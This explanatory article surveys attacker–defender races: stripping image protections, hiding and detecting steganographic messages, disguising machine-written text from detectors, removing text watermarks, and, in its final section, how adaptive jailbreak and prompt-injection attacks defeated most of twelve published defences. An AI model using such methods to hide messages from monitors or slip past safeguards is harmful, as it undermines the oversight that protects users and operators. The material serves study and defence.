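The evidence that removal can reduce quality is stronger. Hönig and colleagues' method damaged textured artworks, as Glaze's developers had said, which may deter an imitator who wants a close copy. This deterrent may be weakening, though. In Pleimling and colleagues' first comparison, people judged pictures made after cleaning with GPT-4o to be better depictions of cats in more than 80% of pairs than pictures made from unprotected images.

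The tools could also do harm if people trust them too much. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that trusting Fawkes might lead people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline. Foerster, quoted by the University of Cambridge, says that artists need to know they are still at risk. Glaze's developers think that artists know the protection is temporary and that critics underestimate them. None of these experiments measured what users believe or whether they post more.

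Even temporary protection could help an artist who expects to lose commissions this year, as long as her imitators don't purify her pictures. It is much less useful for a photograph of a face, which may identify someone for decades. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only laws restricting face recognition can protect people whose pictures are already online.

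## Messages hidden in images

An artist may not mind if LightShed detects her altered pictures, as long as they stay out of the training data. Steganography, the practice of hiding a message in something that looks ordinary, fails completely if the message is detected. A watermark's owner may announce that it is there, but steganographers have to hide that there is a message at all. They have one advantage over the artist, because they can share a secret key with the only person who needs to find the message.

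In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn trace the scientific study of the problem to Gustavus Simmons, who in 1983 described it with a story about two prisoners. Alice and Bob want to plan an escape, but all their messages pass through the warden. If he notices a code or anything encrypted, he will put them both in solitary confinement. Postal censors in the Second World War worked much like this warden. They crossed out long strings of digits, and many also deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they carried a message.

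The warden's task, called steganalysis, is to classify each picture as ordinary or as carrying a hidden message. He succeeds if he can tell the two apart, even if he never reads the messages.

### The trace left by the lowest bit

A greyscale image stores the brightness of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The lowest bit of that number determines whether it is even or odd. Alice can hide a message by overwriting the lowest bit of each pixel with one bit of the message. No pixel changes by more than one level, so nobody can see the difference. An image of a million pixels can carry 125,000 bytes this way.

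A pixel at 100 may become 101, and a pixel at 101 may become 100, but neither can become 99 or 102. Alice normally encrypts the message first, which makes about half of its bits zeros. If she overwrites every pixel, the two values in each pair therefore become about equally common. Pak (2013) gives the expected number of pixels at an even value 2i as

(1 − q/2)·T(2i) + (q/2)·T(2i + 1),

where T is the original count for each value and q is the share of pixels that Alice overwrites. Here is an example with four brightness values:

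| Brightness | Original picture | Half the pixels overwritten | All pixels overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 450 | 400 |
| 101 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
| 102 | 260 | 230 | 200 |
| 103 | 140 | 170 | 200 |

The warden can use a chi-square test, which measures how far each count is from the average of its pair. He squares each difference, divides it by the average, and adds up the results. For the two even values, the total is 43 for the original picture, about 11 when Alice has used half the pixels, and 0 when she has used them all. Ordinary photographs rarely have such evenly matched pairs, so a total near zero is suspicious. Better encryption doesn't help Alice, just as it didn't help the makers of circumvention tools whose traffic looked too random.

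Using fewer pixels helps conceal a message. Kwangsoo Lee and colleagues note that this kind of hiding is still hard to detect when the message is very short and the sender scatters it over the whole picture.

### From F5 to HUGO

A JPEG file stores a picture as coefficients, numbers that describe how strongly certain patterns appear in each small block. Jsteg, a program from 1993, replaced the lowest bits of these coefficients. This tends to even out the counts of paired values that differ only in the lowest bit, such as 4 and 5, which the chi-square test could detect. F5, from 2001, changes a coefficient by moving it one step towards zero, so 5 becomes 4 and −3 becomes −2, which doesn't even out the pairs.

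F5 also makes fewer changes. Suppose Alice wants to hide two bits, m₁ and m₂, in three lowest bits, a, b and c. She arranges them so that

a ⊕ c = m₁ and b ⊕ c = m₂,

where ⊕ gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. If only the first equation is wrong, she flips a. If only the second is wrong, she flips b, and if both are wrong, she flips c. She therefore never has to change more than one of the three bits, and she makes 0.75 changes on average, whereas overwriting two bits directly takes one.

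F5 still left a trace because it made coefficients smaller. Jessica Fridrich and others detected this by estimating the original histogram from the suspicious picture and comparing it with the picture's actual histogram. Another program, OutGuess, used some coefficients to repair the histogram, but its changes were detectable at block edges. *Exploiting Preserved Statistics for Steganalysis* (2004), which attacks another method designed to withstand histogram tests, describes this as a repeated alternation between better hiding and successful attacks. Detectors also began to combine many statistics. Lee and colleagues mention two detectors, with 274 and 324 features, that could detect the more advanced JPEG hiding methods.

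HUGO, a method published in 2010, assigns a penalty to changing each pixel and searches for the set of changes that encodes the message with the lowest total penalty. Penalties are low in sand or grass, where a detector can't easily predict a pixel from its neighbours, and high in a clear sky. According to Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, virtually all methods for hiding messages in digital images now either use such penalties or minimise detectability under a statistical model.

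HUGO's designers invited other researchers to attack it in the BOSS competition (Break Our Steganographic System), which ran from September 2010 to January 2011. They published the algorithm and a large set of training pictures, then gave contestants 1,000 other pictures to classify as containing a hidden message or not. About half contained a message of 0.4 bits per pixel. Fridrich's team won by classifying about 80% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. *Breaking HUGO* (Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues, 2011) is the team's chronological account of the attack.

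This was a fair test of a fixed method, because the contestants knew exactly how HUGO worked and could respond to it. An accuracy of 80% would be far too low for scanning every picture on the internet, because most flagged pictures would contain no hidden message. But it may be enough against a particular suspect, because a detector that is wrong about one in five pictures of either kind will flag about 16 of 20 pictures with messages and only about 4 of 20 without.

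### Detectors that learn their own features

After BOSS, researchers developed rich models, which describe a picture with many different statistics, so that they didn't have to design a new detector for every hiding method. Neural networks then learned what to look for from examples of pictures with and without messages. Barni and colleagues illustrate the progress with HILL, another method that chooses where to hide a message. At the message length used in BOSS, rich models made HILL easier to detect between 2011 and 2016, and neural networks improved on them in 2017 and 2018.

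An ordinary image classifier needs some changes to make a good detector. It usually averages neighbouring values early on, which removes fine noise and leaves the objects in the picture. The evidence a steganalyst needs is in that noise, and the objects make it harder to find, so the network has to keep the full resolution for longer.

These detectors also have to work on pictures from many different cameras. The ALASKA challenge tested this with JPEGs that varied in quality, camera, editing, hiding method and message length. A member of the team that finished first among the research groups wrote *Breaking ALASKA*. People who hide messages can use neural networks too. They can choose changes that cause a neural detector to misclassify the image, which makes the image an adversarial example, or have a network learn how heavily to penalize each change.

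### A limit on every possible detector

A method that defeats all existing detectors may still fail against the next one. To find out what any detector could achieve, researchers compare two probability distributions. Let P_c(x) be the probability that Alice sends picture x when she has nothing to hide, and P_s(x) the probability that she sends it when she is hiding messages. The total variation distance between them is

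V = ½ Σ |P_c(x) − P_s(x)|,

and the relative entropy is

D = Σ P_c(x) ln(P_c(x) / P_s(x)),

which is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Both are zero if the distributions are the same. In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed relative entropy as the measure of security. A method is ε-secure if D is less than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

Let α be the share of innocent pictures that the warden flags, and β the share of pictures with messages that he misses. A warden who guesses has α + β = 1. The best possible detector has

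α + β = 1 − V.

For example, suppose the warden sees only one bit. It is 0 half the time when Alice is innocent and 51% of the time when she is hiding something. If he flags every 0, his false-alarm rate α is 0.50 and his miss rate β is 0.49, which add up to 0.99. Since V is 0.01, no other rule gives a lower sum.

It is hard to calculate V for a long series of pictures, but relative entropy simply adds up if the pictures are independent. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012), which deals with radio signals hidden in noise, uses relative entropy for this reason. The two measures are connected by Pinsker's inequality, V ≤ √(D/2). In the example with one bit, D is about 0.0002 nats, so the inequality gives V ≤ 0.01, which is almost exactly right. If each picture leaks ε, then n pictures leak nε in total, and

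α + β ≥ 1 − √(nε/2).

Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ nats. After 10,000 pictures, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.93, so a warden who flags only 5% of innocent senders misses at least 88% of those who are hiding messages. After 1,000,000 pictures, the minimum sum falls to 0.29, and after 2,000,000 it reaches zero and no longer guarantees Alice any protection.

The bound applies to every detector, including ones not yet invented, so it also covers a warden who keeps old pictures and tests them again in twenty years. However, nobody can calculate ε for real photographs, because nobody knows P_c. HUGO's designers could therefore show that existing detectors did badly against it, but not that every detector must.

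### The square root law

In the example with one bit, Alice's hiding shifted the probability of a 0 by one percentage point. If it had shifted it by two points, D would have been about 0.0008 nats, which is four times as much. In general, the leak from an imperfect method grows roughly with the square of the message length. If Alice hides s bits in each picture, n pictures leak about

n·c·s²,

where c depends on the method. To keep this total at a safe level δ, she has to choose s = √(δ/(cn)), so the whole message can be only

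n·s = √(δn/c) bits long.

Under the square root law, the amount Alice can safely hide grows with the square root of the number of pictures. If she can safely hide 10,000 bits in 100 pictures, she can hide only 20,000 in 400 pictures and 100,000 in 10,000. The safe amount per picture falls from 100 bits to 50 and then to 10. If she keeps hiding 100 bits in every picture, the warden will eventually have enough evidence to catch her, even though each picture is as hard to classify as the first.

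Experiments support the square root law. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) reports that the law closely matched the results of four detection methods over a range of message and image sizes. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it robust as a rule of thumb.

The exact formula depends on whether one counts changes or message length. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) explains that the number of changes must grow as √n, while the message can grow as √n·log n, because the position of a change can also carry information. If Alice changes one pixel out of a million and Bob can tell which one, its position gives him about 20 bits. F5 used the same idea to hide two bits by changing at most one of three values.

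The law also doesn't always hold. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points out that the law's proofs make fairly restrictive assumptions about how Alice hides her message, and that under other models the message can grow in proportion to n. A perfectly secure method leaks nothing, so Alice can hide the same amount in every picture indefinitely.

### Choosing a picture with a secret key

Hopper and colleagues describe a method that doesn't alter pictures. Alice only chooses which ones to send. She needs a source of samples from the same distribution as her innocent messages, and she and Bob need a secret key and a counter that both start at the same number. They also use a pseudorandom function, which turns the key, the counter and a sample into a single bit that looks random to anyone without the key. The method works as follows:

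1. Alice encodes her message with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that Bob can repair mistakes.
2. She draws a sample, such as a photograph, and applies the function to it.
3. If the result matches the next bit of the message, she sends the photograph. Otherwise she draws another and tries again. After a set number of failures, she sends the last one anyway.
4. She increases the counter by one and goes on to the next bit.
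5. Bob applies the same function to each photograph he receives, increasing his counter each time. He then repairs any errors.

If the function were truly random, its result would be unrelated to what the photograph shows, so Alice wouldn't favour any kind of picture. Hopper and colleagues argue that a warden who could detect her messages could also tell the pseudorandom function from a truly random one. Cryptographers believe that no one can do this for a good function with any practical amount of computing. The warden can therefore know the whole method, and even choose the hidden messages, without being able to detect them.

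The proof isn't quite right if the same sample can come up twice. Suppose Alice sends one of three greetings, which she normally uses 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. A greeting that doesn't match won't match on a later try either, so if she keeps drawing until one matches, she will send the most common greeting only about 37% of the time. She can avoid this by drawing at most twice and sending the second greeting whether or not it matches. She then sends the first draw half the time and an unselected second draw the other half, so the frequencies stay exactly the same. More bits will be wrong, so she needs a stronger error-correcting code. Photographs almost never repeat exactly, so repetition is mainly a problem for short texts.

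This key satisfies Kerckhoffs's requirement, and Alice and Bob can easily agree on a new one while they can still meet. But if the warden obtains an old key, he can read the messages in any pictures he has stored.

The method is slow because each picture carries only one bit. A message of 20 letters at 8 bits each takes 160 pictures, plus those needed for error correction. Alice also has to sample about twice as many pictures as she sends. In a later version of the paper, Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed that any secure method of this kind needs the ability to sample from the channel.

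### Generating a picture around the message

Alice can hide much more if she knows the probability of every possible picture. An image generator that draws one pixel at a time provides these probabilities for its own pictures. *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) uses these probabilities to choose pixels that carry a message.

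Alice first encrypts the message with the shared key, so that every string of bits is equally likely. Suppose the generator then gives the next pixel a 70% chance of being dark and a 30% chance of being light. Alice uses a table of joint probabilities for the next bit and the pixel:

| | Dark pixel | Light pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
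| Total | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

If the bit is 0, she makes the pixel dark. If it is 1, she makes it light with probability 0.6 and otherwise dark. Overall the pixel is dark 70% of the time, as it would be without a message. If Bob sees a light pixel, he knows the bit is 1. If he sees a dark one, the probability of a 0 rises from 50% to 71%, and later pixels can settle which bit it is. He can track these probabilities because he runs the same generator and builds the same tables.

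A table whose totals match both distributions is called a coupling. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues prove that a method is perfectly secure exactly when it corresponds to a coupling. Some couplings are useless. If the four entries were 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, the totals would still be right, but Bob could learn nothing about the bit from the pixel. The coupling that carries the most information has the lowest entropy, meaning that its probabilities are as concentrated as possible. Finding it exactly is hard, but fast approximations come within one bit of the minimum entropy and keep the totals exact. An approximation can therefore make the message take longer to send without making it easier to detect.

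Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested their method, iMEC, with generators of text, speech and 32-by-32-pixel pictures. They hid encrypted 80-bit messages and estimated the relative entropy between output with and without a message. For iMEC, this was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while for three earlier methods it was mostly many orders of magnitude larger. In all three kinds of output, iMEC with its largest block size also hid more information per step than the other methods.

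Their estimate that 30 seconds of synthetic voicemail could carry 225 kilobytes seems too high. Their speech generator produces 24,000 samples a second with an average entropy of 0.35 bits each, so 30 seconds has room for only about 32 kilobytes. They probably meant kilobits.

Later work has mostly criticised iMEC's efficiency. *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025) notes that the approximate couplings waste some capacity at every step and are slow to compute when there are many possible outputs. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) confirms that iMEC preserves the original distribution, but adds that Bob receives some bits wrongly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had measured fewer than one error per million bits at their setting, and could reduce this further with longer output.

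A simpler method by Ding and colleagues, which the 2025 paper also describes, uses the key to generate a random number r between 0 and 1. In the example, r below 0.7 means a dark pixel and anything higher means a light one. To send a 0, Alice uses r unchanged. To send a 1, she adds ½ to r and subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. If r is 0.3, a 0 gives a dark pixel and a 1 gives a light one, because 0.8 is above 0.7. If r is 0.1, both 0.1 and 0.6 give a dark pixel, so that pixel can't carry a bit. Bob knows r, so he can tell which pixels to read. The shifted number is as random as the original, so the warden sees the usual share of dark pixels.

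### Why photographs rarely meet the assumption

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that Alice knows the exact distribution of innocent content. If she uses an image generator, she knows that distribution only for the pictures it makes. If the prisoners normally exchange family photographs, the warden can look for signs that a picture is synthetic instead of searching it for a message. Perfect security therefore protects Alice only if she could plausibly send the generator's pictures even with no message to hide.

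Nobody knows the necessary probabilities for real photographs. They depend on the scene, the light, the camera's sensor and all the processing in the phone, and people's habits change over time. According to *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, it is therefore unlikely that anyone will ever build a perfectly secure method for content as complex as digital media. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin constructed perfectly secure codes that use a secret permutation as the key, but their basic model assumes that the parts of the cover are independent of each other, which neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not.

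The method of choosing pictures avoids this problem in principle, because Alice doesn't have to know the distribution if she can sample from it. Hopper and colleagues suggest a video camera pointed at a complex scene as a possible source. But they warn that their proof assumes a perfect source, which can produce independent samples and return to an earlier point, and that a real warden would exploit any flaw in the source. For example, Alice might take ten photographs of the same view and let the function choose which to send. Most people would send the sharpest, so the warden may notice if she often sends a blurred one.

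The picture must also arrive unchanged, because all these proofs assume a warden who only watches. A warden who recompresses every picture could make iMEC's messages unreadable without detecting any. Hopper and colleagues also designed a version for wardens who make limited changes. Even a perfect method doesn't hide Alice's tools. When the University of Oxford announced iMEC, it warned that someone might find a steganography app on the user's phone.

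## Machine-written text disguised as human writing

Someone who passes off a language model's essay as their own needs the whole text to look as if a person wrote it, but has no secret message to protect. The adaptive adversary is whoever maintains the detector, a classifier that labels text as human- or machine-written.

### How detectors score text

A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and usually picking a likely one. Some detectors run a text through a model of their own to see how predictable each token was. DetectGPT, from 2023, also makes slightly altered versions of the text and computes

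d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃),

where x is the text, x̃ is an altered version, and p is the probability the model gives it. Machine-written text tends to sit near a peak, so almost any change makes it less probable. Suppose log p is −300 for a machine-written passage and averages −320 for its altered versions, so d is 20. A person's passage might score −380 and −384, so d is only 4.

Most commercial detectors are trained classifiers. Their makers collect human writing from before 2022, have a language model rewrite each piece, and train a network to tell the originals from the rewrites.

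A paraphrasing tool uses a second model to change a text's wording, sentence structure and sometimes its order. This can move the text off the peak and remove features that a trained classifier relies on. Companies sell such tools as "humanizers".

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with DIPPER, a paraphraser the researchers built and trained on paragraphs from different English translations of the same novels. They set each detector to flag 1% of human texts and paraphrased each machine-written text once, without checking the result against the detector. DetectGPT's detection rate for texts from GPT-2, an older language model, fell from 70.3% to 4.6%. Two other detectors, GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier, had caught less than a quarter of these texts even before paraphrasing.

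Krishna and colleagues proposed that companies store everything their models write and search this database for texts similar in meaning to the one being checked. With 15 million stored texts, the search caught 80% to 97% of paraphrases. But Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased texts five times in a row and reduced the detection rate of a system of this kind to below about 60%. Storing users' conversations also raises privacy concerns.

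### Current detectors

Commercial detectors are now very good at recognising undisguised text. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 machine-written ones. That result is still compatible with a false positive rate of about 1.5%, which would mean 150 false accusations in 10,000 honest essays. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

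Machine-written text is harder to detect when it is disguised. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three commercial detectors on plain machine-written text and on machine-written text that imitated a particular author. According to The Decoder, none of the three missed more than 0.7% of the plain text, but their detection rates dropped sharply on the imitations.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI. Pangram's average score for recent texts fell to between 0.03 and 0.04, close to the human end of its scale. The correlation between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19, so a teacher can't rely on a second detector to settle a doubtful case. The humanizer also made the texts about a quarter longer and used fewer long words.

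Simple paraphrasing doesn't always help text evade detection. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites research in which such paraphrasing made text easier for a successor to DetectGPT to flag, while paraphrasing guided by a detector's output evaded even robust detectors. In *DAMAGE*, Pangram researchers Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) tested a guided attack by training a model to evade their own detector, and reported that the detector withstood it. Outsiders later found a more effective attack, as has happened with many image classifiers.

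### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well any detector could do. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Let TV be the total variation distance between human and machine-written text. The limit on the warden's detector then applies to the share of machine-written texts caught:

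share caught ≤ min(false positive rate + TV, 1).

AUROC is the area under the curve of the share caught, as the false positive rate goes from 0 to 1. The upper limit rises from TV to 1 over a width of 1 − TV, then stays at 1 for the remaining width of TV. The area is therefore at most

(1 − TV)(1 + TV)/2 + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine-written text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that flags 1% of human texts could then catch at most 21% of machine-written ones. To catch 90% at that false positive rate, TV would have to be at least 0.89.

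The bound is certain, but it makes detection hopeless only if TV becomes small. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve. They found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text. To make TV measurable, however, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which ignores most of the information a detector could use.

### More samples from the same source

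In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied that a detector can often examine more than one text. Someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts.

Suppose some turn of phrase appears in 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human ones. A detector that sees one post and uses only this clue is right 60% of the time. If it counts the phrase over 25 posts from the same account, it is right about 85% of the time, and over 100 posts about 98%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the number of samples needed for an AUROC of A grows in proportion to

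(1/δ²) · log(1/(1 − A)),

where δ is the TV for a single sample. If the gap between human and machine-written text halves, the detector needs about four times as many samples. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it saw two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered detection performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

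The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a single text and let the gap between human and machine writing shrink. Chakraborty and colleagues hold that gap fixed above zero, let the number of samples grow, and assume that every sample in a batch has the same kind of author. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound also applies to a batch of 100 posts, but the total variation distance between human and machine writing is much larger for batches than for single posts.

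The first set of assumptions suits a bot that posts every day much better than a student's essay, because the teacher can't ask for 99 more essays from the same source. A longer essay provides more evidence, but its sentences depend on one another, so they provide less than the same number of independent samples. The student may also have written some of the sentences.

### A detector that learns from unlabelled text

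Once an ordinary detector is released, people adjust their text until it passes. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, a study from MIT and Cornell, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) tried to let the detector adapt last by retraining it on the texts it has to classify, without labels showing who wrote them. This is possible because many people use the same models and humanizers, so their disguised texts resemble one another.

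The detector starts with some texts known to be human and an unlabelled mix of human and machine-written ones. In principle, it looks for the classifier that

minimises the share of the mix it labels human, subject to labelling every known human text human.

Suppose the mix contains 400 human and 600 machine-written texts. If the known human texts are typical, the classifier also has to label the 400 human texts in the mix correctly. It can then keep the share it labels as human to the minimum of 40% only by labelling the other 600 as machine-written. In practice, the method estimates what share of the mix is human, sets aside that share of the mix, choosing the most human-looking texts, and trains on the rest as examples of machine writing.

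Ren and colleagues tested this on scientific abstracts. They had an AI agent, Claude Code, write instructions for rewriting machine-written abstracts. The agent checked the detector's verdicts on 15 samples and revised its instructions until most samples passed as human. It needed ten sets of instructions to defeat the detector Pangram.

The study had two main baselines for disguised text: Pangram, which the researchers couldn't retrain, and an ordinary classifier, which they retrained after each round of attack. The classifier was built on the same small network as the new detector but trained only on labelled texts.

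Pangram caught 96% of undisguised machine-written abstracts but only 27% of those disguised to evade it. The new detector caught 93.3% of disguised text. The university's news item, by Adam Zewe, calls this figure "accuracy", but it is a detection rate, which doesn't count human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written. The 27% and 93.3% figures also come from different tasks. Pangram judged whole abstracts and had no chance to learn from the new disguise, while the new detector judged single sentences after training on thousands of unlabelled sentences that included the same disguise.

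The ordinary classifier is a better comparison. The table gives results for this classifier and the new detector from the last of three rounds, with Pangram's for reference. The false positive rates are calculated from the accuracy figures that Ren and colleagues report.

| Detector | What it judged | Disguised text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Abstracts | 27% | About 0% |
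| Ordinary classifier | Sentences | 49% | About 11% |
| New detector | Sentences | 99% | About 10% |

The new detector caught twice as much machine-written text as the ordinary one, with about the same false positive rate. But it wrongly flags a tenth of human sentences, so one flagged sentence is not enough evidence to accuse a student.

### Whether the disguiser could respond

The disguiser could adapt between rounds, but only to an older version of the new detector. Claude Code worked against a frozen copy of the detector until it found instructions that defeated that copy. Ren and colleagues then retrained the detector on unlabelled text that included the new disguise, and measured its performance before the disguiser could respond. The ordinary classifier, by contrast, was tested against a disguise designed for its current version.

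The 93% and 99% therefore measure how well the detector recovers after an attack. Attacks still defeated the frozen copies, although each new copy took more attempts. Ren and colleagues think a detector that keeps adapting would be even harder to attack, but they didn't test one against a disguiser who could keep querying it.

In practice, whether the detector or the evader adapts last depends on when someone needs the verdict. A university can wait until all the essays are in and retrain the detector on them before judging them, when students can no longer change their submissions. An email service must judge each message as it arrives, perhaps before it has seen enough examples of a new disguise. The detector may also do worse if everyone uses a different humanizer, and Ren and colleagues warn that attackers might poison the unlabelled texts.

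A detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human and on machine-written text, can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. In the last round, the new detector reached 94.4%, so the TV between human and disguised sentences was at least about 0.89. The disguise had got the text past the old detector without making it much like human writing. Future models might write more like humans, and if the two distributions ever matched, retraining the detector wouldn't help.

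Detectors can also become outdated when nobody attacks them. When GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, Pangram flagged only 34% of the abstracts it wrote for Ren and colleagues' test, though the company reported 99.5% in its own test. Pangram's results in Ren and colleagues' test improved considerably after an update in May. Changes in human writing are harder to keep up with, because makers of detectors now have trouble finding recent text that they can be sure a person wrote. An ordinary classifier trained on abstracts from 2010 wrongly flagged 14% of human sentences from that year and 27% of those from 2020.

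### Watermarks

A model's owner can make its text easier to detect by adding a watermark, a statistical signal that depends on a secret key. The owner is now the one hiding a signal, and the adversary is anyone who wants to remove it.

In one popular scheme, the key and the previous token determine a "green list" of tokens, and the model favours tokens on that list. Suppose each list contains half the vocabulary. A person who doesn't know the key will use about 100 green tokens in a text of 200, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average, and a count at least that high would occur by chance in about one text in 90,000. The owner can therefore set a false positive rate without knowing how people write.

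The key is meant to keep the green lists secret so that other people can't check a text for the watermark or forge one, but it does this imperfectly. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the lists that follow 181 common words by querying a watermarked model a million times. A person could use these estimates to write text that the detector attributed to the model.

The key does even less to prevent removal, because an attacker can replace green tokens without knowing which ones they are. Repeated paraphrasing with DIPPER cut detection of watermarked passages from 99.3% to 9.7%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Human raters rated 70% of the paraphrases highly for preserving the content.

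Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that no watermark can be strong, meaning impossible to remove without seriously reducing quality, if the attacker has two abilities:

- He can judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
- He can make small random changes that keep the quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can take him to almost any other good answer.

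To remove a watermark from a model's answer, an attacker can change a few words at a time and keep each change only if the answer is still as good. After enough changes, he has something close to a random good answer. Few good answers can carry the watermark, because otherwise the detector would flag many texts that the model didn't write. The attacker's final answer therefore probably doesn't carry it. He doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

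Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks, using a small model to suggest changes and other models, including GPT-3.5, to judge quality. The average signal fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations to 0.7–1.6, too weak to detect at a 5% false positive rate. Where the attack succeeded, GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

The second assumption is harder to check, since nobody can list all the good answers to a prompt and see whether small changes connect them. The proof also lets the attacker change what the text says, as long as it is still a good answer. A student who needs any decent essay on a topic can accept such changes, but someone who needs to keep a particular argument has fewer changes to choose from. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weaker watermarks that survive only copying or light editing, such as keeping machine-written text out of training data.

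## Safeguards on language models

Companies that offer a language model to the public want it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. The comments that malware authors wrote for AI analysts are an example.

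These attackers have more freedom than someone who alters a picture, because they can reword a request in any way that leaves it clear enough for the model to act on.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapted

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Their paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. The defences work in four ways:

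- Three add instructions. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, so that the model doesn't lose track of it.
- Three give the model extra training on examples of attacks.
- Four use a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks like an attack.
- Two hide a secret test in the process. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions probably came from the material it read.

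Nasr and colleagues attacked language-model defences with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human contestants, choosing whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Seven of the defences can be added to any AI agent to protect it from prompt injection. The table shows how they did in a simulated office, with an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack used the same standard wording every time. The adaptive attack searched through up to 800 versions, learning from the earlier ones.

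| Defence | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median tries before first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (instructions) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (instructions) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard (classifier) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
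| Model Armor (classifier) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (secret test) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence. Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block genuine notes.

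A fixed attack can also be too weak to test a defence. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A designer who tested only with the fixed attack would have measured perfect protection from a defence that did nothing. Some defences did lower the adaptive success rate, to 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, although Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search would raise both figures.

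The defences based on extra training did no better. One of them, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. The other two failed in all or nearly all cases. Nasr and colleagues think these defences failed because they relied on attacks that were prepared in advance or too weak, unlike the adversarial training that worked for image classifiers.

Keeping the wording of MELON's hidden request secret gave little protection, because an attacker only needs to know that the second run differs from the first. On one model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with a description of it.

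Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They got past all eight defences they tested, each more than half the time.

Nasr and colleagues left out one kind of defence because their attacks would almost certainly have failed against it. An agent with this defence plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so nothing in the material can add an action to the plan. The protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, but it suits only some tasks. An agent can't plan everything in advance, for example, if the user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

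### The human contest

More than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they beat all 40 challenges. The contestants together succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

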